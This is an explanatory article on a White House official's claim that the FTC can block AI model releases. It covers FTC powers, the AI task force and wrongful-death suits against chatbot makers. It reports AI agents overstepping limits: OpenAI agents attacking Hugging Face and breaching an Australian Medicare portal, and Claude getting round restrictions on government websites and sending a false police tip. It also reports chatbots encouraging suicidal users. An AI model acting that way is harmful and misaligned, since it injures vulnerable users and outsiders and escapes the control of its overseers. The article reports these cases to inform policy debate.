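# The White House claim that the FTC can stop AI models before release

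## What the White House official said about the FTC on CNBC

On Friday 16 October 2026, a host on the American business channel CNBC asked Jay Clayton whether new AI models would stay off the market if the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found bad practices at the companies that make them. "Yes, absolutely," he said. Clayton is the US director of national intelligence and also chairs the White House task force on AI. The FTC is the federal agency that enforces consumer protection law, and it enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. AI companies don't need the FTC's permission to put a model on sale. Taken at face value, Clayton's answer would mean that the government can already block a dangerous model under laws much older than AI models.

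The exchange took place on *Squawk Box*, CNBC's morning programme. A day earlier Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, had reported that the FTC was subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, over harms to consumers. Becky Quick, one of the hosts, cited that report and then asked two things at once: would the FTC enforce vigorously, and would findings of bad practices prevent the release of new models? After his "yes, absolutely" Clayton talked about law enforcement tools and regulatory tools. Unfair practices were a matter for the FTC, he said, and crimes a matter for the Justice Department. (In the same interview he agreed that some AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on computers by themselves, had already broken the rule never to hurt a human.)

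### What he was saying yes to

One half of Quick's question was whether the agency would enforce the law vigorously, which any official on a morning show would promise. The other half was whether the agency's findings would keep a product from going on sale. Agreeing to that is a claim about legal power, which lawyers can check.

Clayton said "yes" right after the second half of the question, which is some reason to think he was answering that half. But the rest of his answer fits the first half better. In the portion that Breitbart transcribed, he sorted the government's tools by type and by agency, and did not describe how a finding would stop a release. He probably meant the "yes" for both halves and had not thought of them as separate questions.

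He also named no statute. His phrase "unfair practices" almost certainly refers to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 also forbids "unfair methods of competition", an antitrust matter, but he was asked about subpoenas over consumer harm, which suggests he meant consumer protection. He mentioned crimes too, but the FTC cannot prosecute anyone. Its staff refer evidence of crimes to the Justice Department, so that part of his answer was about what federal prosecutors could do.

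Clayton may have been saying that the FTC already has this power, in which case he was right or wrong when he spoke, whatever the FTC does next. He may have been disclosing a plan by somebody in government to hold a model back if the investigation turns out badly. Or he may have been warning the companies. A warning can work even if the legal power behind it is doubtful, because a company under investigation may prefer to delay a product rather than find out whether the FTC can block it.

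The circumstances favour reading the remark as a warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force's four leaders, including Clayton, had told AI companies that same week that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force had held its first official meeting the day before the interview. Citing Bloomberg, which relied on a White House account, Stan wrote that no new laws or rules were discussed there. An official who wants companies to behave but has no new rules to offer has to rely on existing ones. Three days after the interview, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the task force as focusing on the use of current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

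The claim also calls for some caution, because if the policy is to pass no new laws, its defenders have a strong incentive to describe existing law as broad.

The remark lost this ambiguity as it circulated, becoming roughly the claim that an FTC investigation could prevent the release of new AI models. That claim is stronger than the original exchange, partly because it attributes Quick's words to Clayton, who only assented to them in two words. It also refers to an investigation, whereas Quick had referred to findings, which were at least the right stage of the process. An investigation collects documents and testimony, and a company under investigation can keep selling its products unless it agrees to stop or someone with the authority orders it to. Findings come later, if at all, and the agency still has to act on them.

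No public clarification from Clayton, the White House or the FTC has come to light.

### What the FTC is

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners are supposed to run it, with no more than three from one party, and the president picks the chair. The commissioners must vote to bring a case, so the agency can't issue orders on one official's word.

Most of the FTC's consumer protection work concerns things that companies are already selling. Mufarrige (2026), speaking as head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, told advertising lawyers that it settles when it can get terms that serve the public and otherwise litigates, as it was then doing against Ticketmaster, Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. Those disputes are about matters such as ticket prices and subscriptions that customers struggle to cancel, and in each case the product had been on the market for years before the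 FTC went to court.

Some other federal agencies must approve products before they are sold. A drug maker, for example, must first show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective. The FTC has a somewhat similar process for large mergers, where the companies must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before they close the deal, but it has no such process for products. If the FTC wants to keep a new AI model from the public, the burden is on the FTC to notice the problem, gather evidence and persuade either the company or a court.

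FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had spent the year playing down any wider role for the agency. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that he told lawmakers in April that the FTC would use its existing authority against deceptive claims about AI and fraud that AI makes easier, but should not be an overarching regulator for the technology. Deciding which models may go on sale sounds a lot like the job he said the FTC should not have. Ferguson's statements alone would not have led anyone to expect Clayton's answer, but the two positions are not strictly contradictory, since an agency can stop one product for breaking a general law without regulating the whole industry.

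### How a model reaches the public

An AI model is the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT. A company first trains it on a huge amount of text and other data, which takes months and a lot of computing power. The company then trains the model further to follow instructions, refuse some requests and, increasingly, carry out long tasks as an agent. Next, it tests how useful the model is and whether it has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The company's own staff are usually using the model by this point.

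Release comes after that, often in stages. A company may first offer the model to a few chosen customers, then to paying software developers, and then to anybody through an app. Throughout, the model stays on computers the company controls, so the company can withdraw it later. Some companies instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. Anybody can then download and run a copy, and ordering the company to withdraw the model will not remove those copies.

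Quick asked only about release, which matters because an order against release would leave the company free to train the model further and use it internally, unless the order covered those things too. Acting before release is also awkward for a consumer protection agency, since no consumer has yet bought or used the product. The FTC would have to argue from what is likely to happen, or from what the company has already told people. But if a model's weights are going to be published, stopping it does much good only before release.

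### Who Clayton is, and what he can order

Walter Joseph Clayton III earned his law degree at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees* (2026). During Trump's first term he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. He was later the US attorney for the Southern District of New York, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The Senate confirmed him as director of national intelligence in July 2026. He replaced Bill Pulte, whose temporary appointment after Tulsi Gabbard resigned had angered many Democrats (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of the AI task force.

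Those earlier jobs may have shaped the answer. Clayton used to chair the SEC, and a company generally cannot sell shares to the public until the registration statement it files with the SEC has taken effect. He might therefore find it natural to think that a regulator with serious concerns can hold a product back. He also paired regulators with prosecutors in his answer, as one would expect from someone who has been both. This is speculation about his thinking, but it is a more charitable explanation than bluster.

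Clayton spoke about what the FTC would do as a well-placed colleague of the people who decide, but he cannot order the agency to act. Congress created his office in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to coordinate the intelligence agencies. The director leads those agencies, advises the president on intelligence and oversees the intelligence budget. The FTC is not an intelligence agency, and the director has no statutory authority over it. Chairing the task force does not give him that authority, because a president cannot transfer the FTC's legal powers to a committee by announcing one.

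Trump has fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners. *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing* (Lima-Strong, 2026) transcribes an April 2026 Senate hearing at which Democrats criticised the firings and pressed the remaining Republican leaders on whether they would enforce the law independently. If the FTC follows the White House closely, Clayton's remark is a better forecast of what the agency will attempt, but the agency's legal powers remain the same.

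Clayton's task force is called the Super Intelligence Force. In the AI literature, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than any human at nearly everything, but since September 2026 US officials have used "super intelligence" for all AI, including simple chatbots. NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) attributes the change to Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". So when the task force's leaders address "SI companies", they mean AI companies in general, and the phrase doesn't imply that Clayton was talking only about a future, more dangerous class of model.

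### The administration's line in September

A month before the interview, the White House had sounded quite different. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that the industry needed to slow down, and had called for stronger government regulation. He was convinced by an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, but Trump dismissed the idea on 14 September. According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) also described him pushing back against the industry's own calls for oversight. On 19 September Trump promised that his government would do nothing to stifle AI's progress,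 but he also announced a new body to coordinate the response when AI systems get out of control.

The next day Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, went on Fox News. He said companies that feared their own technology could simply stop without anyone forcing them. He added that the government had enough tools for problems of this kind and had used them before, according to *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a Business Insider story.

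AI companies would find it hard to "simply stop" because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree to pause together risk breaking antitrust law, which the FTC helps to enforce. Some companies had asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could pause together. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that on 15 September FTC chairman Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption. By October, the head of the task force was suggesting on television that the FTC might hold AI companies back itself, even though its chairman was wary of letting them agree among themselves to hold back.

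Clayton's answer looks like a reversal on compulsion. Kratsios had said that nobody needed to make the companies stop, whereas Clayton agreed, at least on the natural reading, that the government might. His answer also fits poorly with Trump's promise, since blocking the release of a leading company's new model is one of the most direct ways a government can stifle progress. On the law, though, both men held that the existing tools were enough. Kratsios, in that account, did not say which tools he meant, while Clayton agreed that the FTC was one.

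## Whether AI systems have harmed people, as the official agreed

Clayton also agreed on *Squawk Box* that AI had already caused harm. Joe Kernen, another host, brought up Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must never hurt a human. Quick asked whether AI agents had already violated it by encouraging someone to take their own life. Clayton said "Yes" and went on to talk about controlling and monitoring the systems.

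Whether AI systems have harmed people bears on the official's claim about the FTC, because a case that releasing a model is an unfair practice would have to show that the release has caused or is likely to cause injury. Quick's question contained two claims, that an AI system had encouraged a suicide and that it had hurt someone by doing so. The first can be checked against chat logs, but the second is about cause and effect, and families and AI companies are now disputing it in court.

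"Agents" was also an odd word, because the systems in the suicide cases are chatbots, which wrote messages to a person. Agents also caused trouble in 2026, but by interfering with other people's computers.

### Asimov's rule and the real ones

Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 short story "Runaround". The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people and the third to protect itself, unless doing so would break an earlier law. The laws were a plot device, and many of the stories are about how they go wrong.

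In the stories, manufacturers build the laws into the robot's brain. Nobody knows how to do that with an AI model. Developers write down how they want a model to behave and train it to behave that way, and it usually does.

No US law or common industry standard contains Asimov's rule. The closest laws are much narrower ones in California and New York, which require companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. So when Clayton agreed that AI systems had broken the rule, he was not conceding that anybody had broken the law.

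The leading developers' own rules are more relevant, though none is as absolute as Asimov's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For most other harms, Claude is supposed to weigh the risks against the benefits. But if someone's life may be in danger, Claude should always point them to emergency services, whatever the business using the model has instructed. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, forbids the company's models to encourage or enable self-harm.

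Leaving out Asimov's version makes sense, because a model that could never let anyone come to harm by doing nothing would have to interfere constantly in its users' lives and could hardly discuss surgery or boxing. But encouraging a suicide clearly breaks all of these rules, so if a chatbot did that, it failed to meet its maker's own standard.

### The lawsuits over suicides

Megan Garcia brought the first of the well-known suits in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide because of his long and intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. She sued the company, its two founders and Google. Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected that argument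 and let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. On 12 October 2026, four days before Clayton's interview, Character.AI announced that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A Chapter 11 filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, so an early verdict in any remaining case against Character.AI is unlikely.

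Matthew and Maria Raine filed the best-known suit against OpenAI in August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. They allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family and coached him towards suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of its seven claims allege defective design or failure to warn. The Raines plead each of these under both strict liability, which does not require proof that OpenAI was careless, and negligence, which does. They also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which is similar to Section 5 of the FTC Act.

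OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company replied that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that Adam had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had violated its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Adam had used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

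The 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour, since a product that repeatedly tells a user to get help is not simply urging him on. They also suggest that the danger was repeatedly visible in conversations that continued anyway. After the Raines sued, OpenAI added parental controls and alerts for when a teenager seems to be in distress. Companies often improve a product after an accident, and doing so is not an admission that the old version was defective.

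More suits followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 12 of them to be managed together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all 12 until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, possibly because they had sued first and their case might no longer be heard first.

The plaintiffs' lawyers had originally asked the court to join eight suits. Five concerned deaths, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of the dead as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Parental controls could not have protected the three adults. Living users who say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health filed the other three suits. According to The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026),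 plaintiffs across the coordinated cases say that the chatbot reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. They blame features such as its memory for intimate details, its human-like manner and its tendency to agree with the user.

Some of the evidence for encouragement is hard to dispute. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article on a University of Minnesota law journal's site, quotes ChatGPT's reply to Zane Shamblin, the 23-year-old, on the morning of his death. After he indicated that it was time to end his life, the chatbot wrote him an affectionate farewell and told him he had done well. If the quotation is accurate, the answer to the first half of Quick's question is yes, whatever a court decides about the cause of his death.

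Families kept filing suits after the February order. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October, the day Clayton went on CNBC. One concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April. His father, Charbel, says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

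The Habib case may be harder for OpenAI to defend than the Raine case. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. This is so far only the plaintiffs' account, but if they can prove it, OpenAI will not be able to point to earlier suicidal thoughts, as it does with Adam Raine.

By the start of December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the strict liability claims fail and the families will probably have to prove negligence. State attorneys general have also sued over chatbots.

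No court appears to have found, after hearing the evidence, that a chatbot caused anyone's death. Plaintiffs have won some early rulings and at least one settlement. Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, therefore went further than any judge or jury had. He may still be right, since courts are slow and he didn't have to prove his claim in a television interview, but FTC lawyers could not rely on his answer as established fact.

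### How often chatbots fail suicidal users

Lawsuits arise from the worst outcomes, so they give little idea of how common such conversations are. Researchers have tried to find out by giving chatbots messages that a suicidal person might send.

McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide for *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Thirteen clinicians sorted the questions into five risk levels, based on how much a direct answer might help someone hurt themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered any question at the highest risk level. One level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also tended to avoid harmless factual questions.

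*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) tested 29 chatbots, including many sold as mental health aids. The researchers sent each one a series of messages that suggested a growing risk of suicide. By their criteria, no chatbot responded adequately, about half were marginal and the rest were inadequate. But the standard was demanding, and many chatbots lost marks for not supplying the right emergency number, which is much less serious than encouraging a suicide.

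Both teams used short, scripted exchanges, but the families describe conversations that lasted weeks or months. The failure rate in long conversations could well be higher. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. In a separate test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's newest model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version.

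The 9% failure rate shouldn't be applied to all 1.2 million people each week, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being hard and most real ones are probably easier. The company also wrote the standard and graded the responses, so the improvement is more believable than the exact score. Mathias Habib died about six months after OpenAI published those results. If his family's account is right, the problem continued despite the improvement.

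None of these figures shows how many deaths chatbots have caused. The World Health Organization counts more than 700,000 suicides a year, or about 9 for every 100,000 people. At that rate, around 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. This estimate is crude because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world, but it shows why a list of people who used ChatGPT and later died proves little by itself. ChatGPT may also have prevented some deaths, and those cases would not lead to lawsuits. The better evidence in any single case is what the chatbot wrote and what else was happening in the person's life.

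The evidence also concerns older models. McBain and colleagues tested models that the companies have since replaced several times, and the coordinated suits centre on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A lawyer trying to stop a new model would have to show that it was likely to fail in the same way.

### What agents did to other people's computers

The other kind of harm has a shorter history. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating the two companies amid scrutiny of AI security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. By the day of Clayton's interview, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October 2026 report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

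The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had the largest political effect and prompted Amodei's call for a slowdown. Developers use Hugging Face to share AI models and data sets. The attack was alarming partly because so many developers download files from the site and run them on their own machines.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an Information Age report of November 2026, says the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both descriptions seem fair. The breach may have done little damage, but an agent got into a government system and the government was not told for about three months.

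On 9 October, a week before the interview, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude took these actions during tests and while Anthropic staff were using the model. In most cases, it got around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

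In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was marked as spam. *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, an October 2026 report in The Business Times, covers this episode among others. The police called the two-month delay before they heard of it "unacceptable". Detectives who believed such a tip could spend weeks on the wrong suspect.

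None of these incidents is known to have caused bodily injury, so they would be weak evidence that AI has broken Asimov's rule. They do show that agents sometimes do things to outsiders that nobody asked them to do, and that the outsiders may not hear about it for months. Because of those delays, the list of published cases is probably incomplete.

### Why the law treats these injuries differently

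American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which makes it harder to hold a company liable when its chatbot encourages one. Others are usually liable only if they had a special duty of care or did something that overwhelmed the person's judgement. The families' focus on design helps them with this problem. They argue that OpenAI built a product that makes vulnerable people dependent on it. That claim fits product defect law more easily than a complaint about particular sentences, and it gives the families an answer to the argument that the sentences are protected speech.

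Some of the alleged harm is to people other than the user. In December 2025 the estate of a woman in Greenwich, Connecticut, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Fortune (2025) called it the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The estate alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" to release the product. It seeks damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

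The son's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that case because the mother's estate was already suing in state court. He refused in April 2026 and, according to Courthouse News, accused the defendants of having "repeatedly misstat[ed] the law". Seeborg ruled on whether the two cases could run side by side, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame. But The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he treated harm to a third party and harm to oneself as separate questions.

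OpenAI has a further defence when the victim is someone other than the user. A woman is suing it in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the harm doesn't depend on persuading a user, so the chain of cause and effect is short. Server logs may record most of it, and a company would struggle to defend the break-in as free speech. A criminal case would still be difficult because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is aimed at people who intentionally access computers without authorisation, and a prosecutor might find that nobody at the company meant the agent to do so. The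 system's owner could sue for negligence instead, but might recover little if the damage was small.

The suicide cases are the more natural ones for the FTC to bring. The people who died were using a consumer product, and the agency had begun studying companion chatbots in 2025. Hugging Face and the Australian government were not harmed as OpenAI's customers, so the agency would find it harder to connect those incidents to consumers. But the agent incidents seem to have turned the argument towards slowing down new models, while the suicide cases involve chatbots that were already on sale.

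## The FTC chairman's part in the White House task force

Clayton has no authority over the FTC, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps run Clayton's task force. The two had been working together for nearly two weeks when Clayton talked about the FTC on CNBC. He may have known what Ferguson intended to do, though he could infer little from that about whether a court would allow it.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October 2026, five days after AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord. In the post, quoted in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, he gave it the job of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It is also supposed to protect Americans' interests and handle the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, critical infrastructure operators and AI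 companies, among others. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Who is on it and what it has to produce

News outlets disagreed about whether Ferguson would co-lead the task force. The Associated Press named Clayton as the leader and listed Ferguson as a member. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force* for Semafor, wrote that Clayton and Ferguson would lead it together, and Axios reported the same.

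The fuller accounts of Trump's post mostly settle Ferguson's role. *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (The American Bazaar, 2026) lists Clayton as the leader, with three co-leaders: FTC chairman Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) calls those three vice chairs. So Ferguson is one of Clayton's three deputies. Semafor's version overstates his prominence relative to Michael and Kupor, and the Associated Press's understates it.

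Riley, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists three more senior members: Vice President JD Vance, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March, will advise from outside government. None of the reported members comes from the Justice Department, which is a little odd because Clayton said on CNBC that crimes should be sent there.

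The task force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the clock started with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. It will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches, and recommend how agencies could respond better under powers they already have. Under its charter the group must plan for threats that AI makes possible while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture". (Regulatory capture is when an industry gets control of the rules that are meant to restrain it.)

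Blocking a release is hard to reconcile with much of this. On 30 September, about two weeks before he said "yes, absolutely", Clayton rejected Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he told CNBC. Officials can oppose slowing the whole industry and still want to stop one dangerous model, and I suspect many hold roughly that view. But a task force with this charter would presumably treat blocking a release as a last resort.

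### What the task force can order

No one has shown that the task force can order companies to do anything. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that it has no statutory authority and no budget. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Clayton said it would review current law and consider what Congress might do. He expected oversight to develop through discussion, and compared this to how financial firms had worked out risk models with their regulators.

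In October the task force nevertheless told AI companies to give notice of incidents and remedy them at once. This was sensible, since outsiders had learned of several of the summer's agent incidents months late. But a president generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on this, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. If Trump could not impose such a duty himself, neither can a task force he announced on social media. A company that ignored the instruction would break the law only if a statute, contract or order already required it to report.

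Companies still have good reason to comply, in large part because Ferguson, one of the four people behind the instruction, runs the FTC. The agency can demand documents and sue, and it was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that kept quiet after the warning would also find it harder to persuade a judge later that it had taken the danger seriously.

### What Ferguson has said about AI companies

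On 15 September, at Georgetown University, Ferguson criticized AI companies for seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports his argument that regulations would keep new competitors out and an exemption would further protect established companies. He said this was his personal opinion. He also said that Trump would set AI policy for the federal government, though earlier heads of an independent agency would not usually have put it that way.

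Ferguson's next public warning was that he would hold humans accountable for "rogue" AI rather than blame the tools, as Bolt (2026) reported on 28 September in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. Under this approach, a company could not excuse itself by saying that its agent did something nobody told it to do. But the approach concerns who is held responsible after something has gone wrong, so a company could accept it completely and still release its next model on schedule.

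According to press reports, Ferguson also thinks that companies should not release unsafe systems. That is the closest he has come to Clayton's answer, but it is still not very close. Nearly everybody agrees with that view, including the companies. The disagreements are about which systems are unsafe and who decides, and Ferguson's reported view does not address either question.

These statements are more consistent than they look. Ferguson dislikes industry-wide rules because big companies can afford to follow them and small ones often cannot. Suing one company under a general law avoids or reduces that problem. But if the FTC won a case by arguing that every developer must run expensive safety tests before release, it would create much the same barrier through the courts.

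Ferguson's record before 2026 suggests caution about the legal theory. In 2024, the FTC, then controlled by Democrats, brought a case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. The FTC alleged that one feature could produce detailed fake customer reviews, and the settlement barred the company from offering the feature. Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented because he objected to treating an AI tool as illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the Rytr order aside.

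An agent that breaks into a computer system on its own is a different problem from a customer who writes fake reviews, so Ferguson could support a case about agents without contradicting himself. But lawyers for an AI company would quote his Rytr dissent against him, particularly if the FTC's case depended on what a model might do after release.

### Who decides at the FTC

Under a 1950 reorganisation plan, the FTC chairman supervises the staff, assigns their work and decides how to spend the agency's money, although the other commissioners must approve his choices for the most senior jobs. He can therefore put more lawyers on an investigation or let it stall. He can also sign a civil investigative demand, the FTC's civil subpoena, if the Commission has already passed a resolution authorising that type of investigation.

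The FTC chairman needs the Commission's approval to sue, ask a judge for an injunction, or accept a settlement. Approval normally requires a majority of the commissioners taking part.

By the April 2026 Senate hearing, the five-seat FTC had only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, a former Senate antitrust aide. Both were Republicans. Trump had fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, and a third Republican, Melissa Holyoak, had left later that year to become a federal prosecutor in Utah.

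With two commissioners taking part, both have to agree, since one vote is not a majority. Meador can therefore effectively veto any attempt to block a model. The FTC also had only two members for more than a year from early 2017, but one was a Republican and the other a Democrat, so anything it did had support from both parties. The current two are both Republicans chosen by the same president, which makes them a much weaker check on each other.

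The FTC's quorum rule counts only commissioners who are in office and not recused from the matter. So if Meador resigned or Trump fired him, Ferguson could apparently vote to sue by himself. A company would certainly challenge a case brought that way, and I don't know how a court would rule.

Ferguson's two jobs could also raise doubts about whether he can judge a case impartially. Stan noted that Ferguson is investigating two of the companies the task force is meant to coordinate with, and that he was in the room when they signed the accord. This would matter less if the FTC sued in federal court, because a judge would decide the case. But the FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative judge, and the commissioners then hear the appeal. In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order because the chairman had given a speech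 that seemed to prejudge the case while it was pending. Ferguson's general remarks about rogue AI probably wouldn't disqualify him. But if the task force said publicly, with Ferguson's name attached, that a particular company had broken the law, that company would have a good argument that he should not judge its case.

### How far the president controls the agency

For most of the FTC's history, the president could choose its chairman but could not easily tell the agency what to do. The FTC Act lets the president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner over policy, the Supreme Court held that the president could fire commissioners only on those grounds. Commissioners could therefore vote against the president's wishes in a case without being fired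 for it.

Trump has challenged this arrangement in two ways. In February 2025 he signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that requires the FTC and most other independent agencies to send their significant regulations to the White House for review and to consult it on their priorities. The order also makes the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law binding on federal employees in their official work. An FTC lawyer who thought Section 5 did not cover unreleased models could not argue that in court if the president had taken the opposite view.

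Trump also fired the two Democrats, Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, who sued. Bedoya later dropped out, and the case became *Trump v. Slaughter*. Slaughter won in the lower courts in 2025, but that September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. The justices agreed to decide whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and whether a court can prevent a removal at all.

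The Supreme Court justices heard argument in Trump v. Slaughter in December 2025, and most of them sounded ready to side with Trump. If they did, a president can fire an FTC commissioner for refusing to bring a case, or for insisting on one. If they sided with Slaughter, commissioners regain some legal protection, but its practical effect depends on whether judges can reinstate a fired commissioner. When Trump fired the Democratic commissioners, Ferguson said the president had the constitutional authority to do so.

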